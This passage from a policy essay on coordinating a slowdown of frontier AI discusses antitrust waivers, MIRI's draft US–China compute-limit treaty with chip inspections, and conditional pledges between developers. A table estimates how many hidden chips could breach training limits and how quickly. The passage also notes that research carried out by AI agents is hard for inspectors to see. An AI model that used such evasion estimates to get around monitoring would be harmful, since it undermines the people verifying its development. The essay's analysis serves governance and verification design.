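Amodei has therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the discussions, not join them. As Constantin explains, the European Union cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies there must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The EU's only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

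Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to release models could also use the meetings to keep prices high and shut out newcomers. An exemption would be safer if it covered only a published list of topics, expired after a year or two, and required a government official to attend the meetings.

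Antitrust law is a poor reason to do nothing, though. ABC News reports that Altman has said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company can slow down on its own, and it can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Competitors can also lobby Congress together for a law that requires all of them to slow down, because American courts protect the right to petition the government.

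### MIRI's draft agreement

Two American companies could check on each other through embedded evaluators. Rival countries would probably want evidence that is harder to fake, such as inspectors' counts of the specialised chips that AI development needs in large numbers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, relies on such counts. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which might take decades.

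The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are well below the 10^26 at which California's safety law starts to apply, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took four or five times as much computing as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because improving algorithms make the same computing yield more capability every year.

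Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips, using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. There, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have to do this in person at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

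We can roughly estimate what such inspections could detect by assuming that each hidden chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half of an H100's maximum speed at low precision.

| Hidden chips | Cost | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 1 week | 2 years |
| 16,000 | $500 million | 17 hours | 10 weeks |

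A cheat with 1,600 chips could break the ban within a week and might well go unnoticed. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same cheat two years. Finishing it in ten weeks would take 16,000 chips, which would draw about 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to detect a very large secret project than a small breach. As algorithms improve, a cheat could achieve more with each hidden chip.

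An agreement without inspections would be much weaker. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and each would gather its own evidence about the other. They would not need a neutral judge whom both trust, but nobody would have the authority to settle a dispute over whether one of them had cheated.

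The draft's ban on certain kinds of research is its weakest point. The ban is included because better algorithms can make AI more dangerous without a larger training run, but research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count. AI agents can now do much of this research, and an inspector might see only an approved facility running an approved model. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and acknowledged that further advances could make their plan less effective. As of December 2026, it may already be late for the version they designed.

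They also concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. A pact to slow development could use the same methods with higher limits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to start preparing ways to verify an agreement.

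Any agreement lasts only until someone outside it catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Members could gain more time by denying chips to outsiders. Amodei supports three bills along these lines, according to Mowshowitz.

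### Does everyone wait for everyone else?

One objection is that conditional promises let everybody look responsible while nobody slows down. Companies wait for their rivals and Washington to act, and American officials wait for China, so the race continues even if all of them are sincere.

Whether a conditional promise leads to a slowdown depends on its wording. If two companies each promise to slow down after the other has done so, both can keep their promises forever without slowing down. If each promises to slow down on 1 March provided that the other has made the same promise by then, both must slow down once both have signed. A company also loses almost nothing by signing if the other refuses, because its promise then never takes effect. A company that would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race therefore has little reason not to sign.

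A conditional promise can turn a contest into a coordination problem. It works best when each developer would hold back if it could be sure the others would, as in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust. It can also work on a follower that would rather race while the leader pauses. In the example with a leader and a follower, racing while the leader pauses is worth 0.28 to the follower. But if the leader will pause only when the follower does, the follower has to choose between a joint pause, worth 0.20, and a joint race, worth 0.02.

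The difficulty is that the leader must be willing to carry out its threat to race. If the follower refuses and the leader races, the chance of disaster rises from 6% to 15%, and the leader does slightly worse than if it had paused anyway. The threat also endangers people outside the dispute. A law that punishes the follower would be safer and more credible.

Unanimous agreement is also harder to reach in larger groups. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of signing, all five will sign only 33% of the time, but at least four will sign 74% of the time. A promise that takes effect with four signatures is therefore much more likely to lead to a slowdown, though the fifth developer would remain free to race. The best number of signatures to require depends on how close the fifth developer is to superintelligence and whether the government can restrain that developer.

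A company that expects its rivals to refuse can also make a conditional promise without expecting to have to keep it. Its efforts to bring about the condition are therefore relevant. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. Yet Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said on X that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios reported. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but if it says it is waiting for binding rules and keeps opposing them, it is helping to delay them.

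### What a developer can do meanwhile

A developer that accepts the oversight condition cannot race while it waits for others to sign, so its conditional promise should cover only the further slowdown that makes sense if they join.

It should make that promise specific by naming the rivals, the deadline, the length of the slowdown, the measure of progress and an outside judge, and it should ask the Justice Department about the text before publishing it. The two leading companies can evidently exercise some restraint even without an agreement. Besides Anthropic's delays, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin.

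It can also prepare for inspections before anyone agrees to them. If developers start keeping tamper-proof records of how they divide their computing power between products, safety work and training, inspectors can later tell whether a company has slowed down. Without them, a company could exaggerate its earlier pace and claim to have cut back. The records would also make public a figure that METR tried and failed to examine at Anthropic.

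The developer should support rules that would bind it as well as its rivals, publish its position on each bill, and explain any attempt it makes to weaken one. It should keep doing so when it is ahead, because it then has the most to lose from such rules and its support would be most convincing.

Finally, the developer has to decide what to do if the deadline passes and nobody has signed. It can publish the refusals, change the terms and set a new date. If its rivals refused, it would no longer have to slow down by the extra amount it had offered, but it would still have to meet the oversight condition.
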